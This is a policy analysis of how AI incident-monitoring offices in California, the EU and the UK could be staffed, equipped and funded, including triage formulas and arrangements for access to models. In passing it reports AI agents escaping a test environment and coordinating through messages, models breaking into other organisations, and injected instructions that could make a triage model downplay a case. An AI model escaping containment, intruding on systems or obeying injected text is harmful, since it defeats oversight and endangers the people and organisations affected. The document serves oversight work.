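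New York and Illinois will charge large developers the cost of running their schemes, so their offices may be able to grow without competing for general tax revenue. A scheme like California's costs about $3.2 million in its first year. If ten developers split that equally, each would pay about $320,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

### The AI Office and the UK's institute

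The EU's AI Office is much larger, but published staff figures differ. Before enforcement began, the European Commission said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, Stan counted 36 in the unit that oversees the largest models. Vacancies or different counting dates could explain the gap. Most of the office's safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

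The office is also growing. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Forkast describes a drive to recruit 40 contract staff, probably the same one, and gives a new total of about 165. That total seems to add the 40 recruits to the figure of 125 on the European Commission's website. Adding them to 140 would give about 180. The recruits include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so only some of them will be able to test a model.

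These figures don't show how many people handle incidents. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has well over 100 responsibilities. If the 40 people in the safety unit spent a quarter of their time on incidents, that would equal ten full-time incident staff.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. It tests models and does research, and no law requires developers to send it incident reports.

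| Body | All staff | Staff closest to incident work | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 1,914 | 2 | $618,000 a year for SB 53 |
| California Department of Justice | 6,093 | 8, for all its work on SB 53 | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 | 36 to just over 40, with many other duties | €46.5 million initially |
| UK AISI | About 250 | About 90 technical staff, with no duty to process reports | £100 million initially |

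Several think tanks want the AI Office to grow faster. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, reports that eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter, and predicts that enforcement will depend on complaints until then. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, also wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units.

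Growing from 40 to 160 people in four years would require a net gain of 30 a year. The office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, so that pace seems possible if few people leave. Incident work alone would probably not justify 160 people, but the office must also review developers' safety reports, evaluate models and supervise some high-risk products.

### Seven jobs

An incident office has to do at least seven jobs, and few people can do more than two or three of them well.

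| Job | What it involves | Useful background | In the hypothetical clinic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Taking calls, checking that reports are complete, protecting reporters' identities | Emergency calls, casework | Asks whether patients are still taking wrong doses |
| Triage | Deciding how urgent a case is and who should handle it | Safety work in medicine, transport or industry | Alerts the health authority the same day |
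| Forensic analysis | Reconstructing events from logs | Cybersecurity incident response | Finds the delete command and the permission granted on 1 March |
| Model evaluation | Rerunning the model to find what causes the behaviour | Machine-learning engineering, experimental design | Repeats the disk-space request 1,000 times |
| Statistics | Estimating how often the problem occurs | Epidemiology, official statistics | Estimates one deletion every five weeks across 25 clinics |
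| Law | Demanding evidence, protecting secrets, imposing penalties | Regulation, data protection | Demands the software firm's records |
| Liaison | Working with developers, victims and other authorities | Experience in industry or at another regulator | Warns the other clinics |

Monitoring needs more than one kind of expert, as the questions that Arnold and Llerena wanted answered about the Hugging Face breach show. Some of these questions, which they credit to the researcher Stephen Casper, were about how impressive or worrying the agents' behaviour was. A security engineer could judge how hard it was to escape from OpenAI's test environment, but a model evaluator would have to work out whether the prompts and incentives had pushed the agents towards cheating, and how much the models' safeguards differed from those of the public versions.

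Arnold and Llerena also asked how OpenAI detected the breach, how long it took to respond, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what it would change before restarting the tests. Investigators would need to interview managers and read internal messages to answer these questions. The European Commission can interview developers' staff during an investigation, as McNeil notes. The AI Office therefore needs people trained to interview, since even a good machine-learning engineer may do it poorly.

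Intake jobs are usually the lowest paid, but they require more care than that pay suggests. The AI Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for people who use AI products. An intake officer who forwards a whistleblower's message to the developer with the wrong details could reveal who sent it. Intake officers also should not prepare fines, because employees would be less willing to speak openly to them.

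### The technical systems

A small office can manage with simple systems, but some of them stop working as the number of reports grows.

| System | Enough for 20 reports a year | What 5,000 reports would require |
|---|---|---|
| Secure intake | An encrypted web form, file upload and a telephone number | A direct connection to companies' own incident systems |
| Case database | A small encrypted database that records who opens each file | Case-management software with incident numbers that other agencies share |
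| Duplicate detection | An official who remembers the other cases | Software that suggests matches for a person to confirm |
| Log analysis | One isolated computer with search tools | Several isolated computers, with AI to help read the logs |
| Access to models | A named contact at each developer | Standing agreements with time limits and tested accounts |
| Computing | Rented for each case | A yearly budget with some held in reserve |

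Duplicate detection has to change the most as the number of reports grows. Comparing every report with every other means checking 190 pairs for 20 reports, but about 12.5 million for 5,000. Log analysis needs an isolated computer from the start, because logs from an attack can contain working passwords and malicious code.

Offices should buy these systems ready-made where they can. The new 911 system at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is a cautionary example. Cal OES expected to finish it by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019 and now expects to finish in 2030, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review. One problem Cal OES identified was the difficulty of resolving faults among four suppliers. A database for AI incidents is a far smaller project, but an office with two staff would also be unable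 to manage four suppliers.

Computing needs depend on how rare the behaviour is. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

At the clinic agent's error rate of 4 in 1,000, investigators would need about 750 trials, which would cost $1,500 at an assumed $2 each. If the agent made the error once in 10,000 requests, investigators would need 30,000 trials. Those would cost $60,000, about a tenth of what Cal OES receives for SB 53 in a year.

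The trials also need a realistic test environment. For the clinic, engineers would have to copy the records system and fill it with invented patient data. Reproducing the Hugging Face breach would be much harder, because about 700 agents took part over several days and built on one another's discoveries. Investigators could test individual steps, such as whether one agent leaves messages for another, but would probably never recreate the whole event.

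### Where AI can help, and where its errors matter

People cannot read everything in a large investigation. The Hugging Face agents' message board held 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 1,170 hours to read at one minute each. Wijk and colleagues therefore used AI for much of the reading.

For some tasks, an AI error does little harm. If a model mistranslates a report or copies the wrong date into the database, an official who reads the original will notice. If software overlooks a duplicate, staff lose a few hours. But if it merges reports of two different incidents, the second disappears from the queue, so a person should confirm every merge.

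Urgency is where errors are most dangerous. Suppose an office receives 5,000 reports a year, of which 50 are urgent. An AI model recognises 95% of the urgent reports and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

(50 × 0.95) + (4,950 × 0.10) ≈ 543 flagged reports

Officials would first read the 543 reports that the model flagged, instead of searching through all 5,000. But if they closed the other 4,457 without reading them, they would miss two or three urgent reports every year. Checking a random 5% of the unflagged reports would give them only about a one-in-eight chance of finding even one of these.

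People should therefore read every report, in an order set by the model. Any report that mentions a death, continuing harm or an agent that has not been contained should go straight to the official on call, however the model ranks it. Managers could measure how often urgent reports are missed by adding invented ones to the queue, as in the drill before near-miss reporting begins.

A report or log file can also contain hidden instructions telling the triage model to treat the case as trivial, so the model should have no power to close a case, delete a file or send a message. It would also be unwise to use a developer's model to assess complaints about that developer. An open-weight model running on the office's own machines would avoid this conflict of interest in most cases and keep confidential reports in-house.

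### A staffing formula

A simple formula gives the number of people an office needs to work on cases:

staff = (*R* × *t* + *I* × *v*) ÷ *H*

*R* is the number of reports a year and *t* is the hours needed to triage each one. *I* is the number of investigations and *v* is the hours each takes. *H* is the hours one person can spend on cases in a year.

Assume that *H* is 1,500 hours, after holidays, illness, training and meetings. Triage takes four hours, enough to read the report, call the developer, check for related cases and record a decision. An investigation takes 500 hours. The Hugging Face inquiry suggests that this is a reasonable minimum. Three people published their findings four weeks after starting, which amounts to 480 hours of work if they all worked full-time. OpenAI had limited what they could examine, so a complete inquiry would take longer.

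A lower reporting threshold should reduce the share of reports that deserve an investigation, because more of the reports will describe near misses and minor harm. The table assumes that the office investigates 25% of 20 reports, 5% of 500 and 1% of 5,000.

| | 20 reports | 500 reports | 5,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Hours of triage | 80 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours of investigation | 2,500 | 12,500 | 25,000 |
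| **Staff needed** | **1.7** | **9.7** | **30** |
| Staff if AI cuts triage to one hour | 1.7 | 8.7 | 20 |
| Staff if each investigation takes 1,500 hours | 5.1 | 26.3 | 63.3 |

At 20 reports a year, investigations take up 97% of the work, so AI triage would save almost no staff time. At 5,000 reports, the office would need ten fewer people with AI triage. The share of incidents investigated affects staffing even more. If the office investigated 5% of the 5,000 reports instead of 1%, it would need about 97 people instead of 30.

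These results suggest that Cal OES's two posts could cover 20 reports a year if both people were skilled investigators. There may be fewer than 20 under SB 53's present definition of an incident. If the legislature lowered the threshold so that 500 reports arrived, triage would take 2,000 of the two people's 3,000 hours, leaving time for two investigations of 500 hours each. The AI Office, with the equivalent of ten people on incidents, could handle 500 reports and 25 such investigations.

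The formula leaves out managers, IT staff, lawyers preparing penalties and anyone who analyses usage data. It also treats staff as interchangeable, which matters most in small offices, because 1.7 people cannot cover seven jobs. Staffing one desk day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about six people. An on-call rota needs fewer people, but two staff would each be on call every other week. Cal OES could reduce this burden by having its existing emergency staff take calls at night and wake an AI specialist only when necessary.

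Much larger reporting systems need faster triage. NASA's aviation system has averaged about 40,000 reports a year since 1975. Triage alone would occupy 107 people at four hours per report, but only nine at 20 minutes. An office can work that fast only when it already understands most of the events and the reports arrive in a standard form. Drug regulators can also use computers to look for unusual concentrations of side effects instead of investigating each report. An AI office will spend its first few years on events that nobody has seen before, so it should expect each employee to handle fewer reports.

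### When several incidents arrive together

The formula gives an average, but incidents don't arrive evenly. An office that receives 500 reports a year averages about ten a week. Even if the reports were independent, about two weeks a year would have 16 or more by chance. Real incidents are more likely to cluster, because one faulty model can affect many companies on the same day and one well-known case can lead other companies to check their logs.

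In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted ten days apart that their models had broken into other organisations. If each investigation had required 500 hours, the two would have taken all of a two-person office's time for more than 12 weeks.

Hiring enough permanent staff for the busiest month would leave many idle for the rest of the year. An office could instead train people at other agencies and call on them when needed. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, according to Pisonero Hernández. A health authority could lend a doctor to a case like the clinic's. Reserve staff would need security clearance and practice with the case database in advance, since nobody has time to arrange either during an emergency.

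Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, created in 1996, American states can send each other equipment or other help in disasters and claim back the cost. California, New York and Illinois could make a similar arrangement to share AI investigators, because their laws define incidents in almost the same words. They would first have to settle whether visiting investigators may read confidential reports, which the California and Illinois laws do not make clear.

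Smaller countries may need to share staff permanently. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries supported an international body to monitor AI safety. If such a body employed model evaluators, a country with five incidents a year could borrow an evaluator for a few weeks. The country would still need its own staff to take calls and contact victims in the local language.

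### Pay and hiring

In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. Transformer compares these with pay packages at the leading AI companies that can reach seven figures. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office can hire only EU citizens, and political pressure to balance nationalities slowed hiring further. At the time, the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser.

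AISI avoided some of these problems. It could pay more than most of the civil service, hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and skip much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025. Its experience suggests that governments can attract technical staff without matching AI companies' pay, although AISI may also be more attractive because its staff do research and don't have to enforce a law.

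Of an incident office's seven jobs, only model evaluation depends mainly on knowing how developers train and test models, so the office can fill the other posts from outside the small group of experts who know this. It could pay two or three evaluators on a special pay scale and hire experienced accident investigators, nurses and statisticians at normal public-sector rates. In the clinic case, a nurse might notice sooner than a machine-learning engineer that a missing medication record is more dangerous for a patient on blood thinners.

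Former employees of developers would bring useful knowledge, but also conflicts of interest. Someone who still owns shares in OpenAI should not investigate it. The office could require new staff to sell such shares and bar them from their former employer's cases for a year or two. Because there are few large developers, the office would then need at least two evaluators, so that one is always free to take the case.

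### Access to the models

Even a well-staffed office depends on developers, because only they hold the models and the complete logs. The AI Office can now compel access, but American states' incident laws give their offices no comparable power.

To investigate an incident, the office needs the exact version of the model involved, with the same tools, permissions and safeguards it had at the time. The public version may not be enough. An investigator testing ChatGPT would learn very little about the Hugging Face breach, because an unreleased model without the usual filters carried out most of it.

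A monitoring office probably shouldn't keep its own copy of an advanced model. The weights would be an obvious target for thieves, and few public offices could protect them as well as the developer does. Investigators could instead run their own test software on the developer's machines. The developer might then supply a slightly different version from the one involved in the incident, perhaps by mistake. To guard against this, the developer could send the office a hash of the model's files when it first reports the incident, and an independent engineer could later check that the model under test produces the same hash.

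Offices should have a standing agreement with each developer before an incident occurs. It could name a technical contact, set a limit of two working days for access, and specify who pays for computing. Staff could test the agreement once a year by requesting access to a harmless model and timing the response, since a developer that is slow in a test is unlikely to be faster in a real incident.

Who pays also affects independence. The free model access that Wijk and colleagues received from OpenAI was worth almost two-thirds of Cal OES's yearly funding for SB 53. An office that relied on similar gifts would have to ask the company under investigation for permission to look further. Legislators could avoid this by requiring developers to provide the computing, up to a limit that an independent official sets, or by paying for it from the fees that large developers already owe in New York and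 Illinois.

### Contracting out

Outside evaluators can supply skills that an office needs only occasionally. Arnold and Llerena expect governments to rely on these evaluators to some extent, and think they would have been well suited to establishing the facts of the Hugging Face breach.

Whether contracting saves money depends on how often the office needs the skill. Cal OES's budget averages $309,000 per post, including whatever it spends on systems. If an outside evaluator charged $300 an hour, the same money would buy 1,030 hours, enough for about two 500-hour investigations. An office that expects one investigation a year should probably hire a contractor, while one that expects five should employ its own evaluator. Five contracted investigations would cost $750,000, more than Cal OES's whole budget for SB 53.

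The availability of evaluators may be a bigger problem than their price. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. Demand is also rising, since six large companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An office that starts looking for an evaluator on the day of an incident may find that the best ones already work for the developer involved.

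The office could pay two or three organisations a yearly retainer to keep trained evaluators available, and require each to declare its work for developers. If one had recently audited OpenAI, another would take an OpenAI case. Each contract should also give the office the evaluators' code, data and notes, so its own staff can repeat the tests and learn from them.

Some decisions should stay with officials. A contractor can report how often a model deletes the wrong files, but an official should decide whether to warn the other clinics or demand more records. The office therefore needs at least one employee who understands model evaluation well enough to question the contractor's method. Otherwise it would depend on the testing firms instead of the developers.
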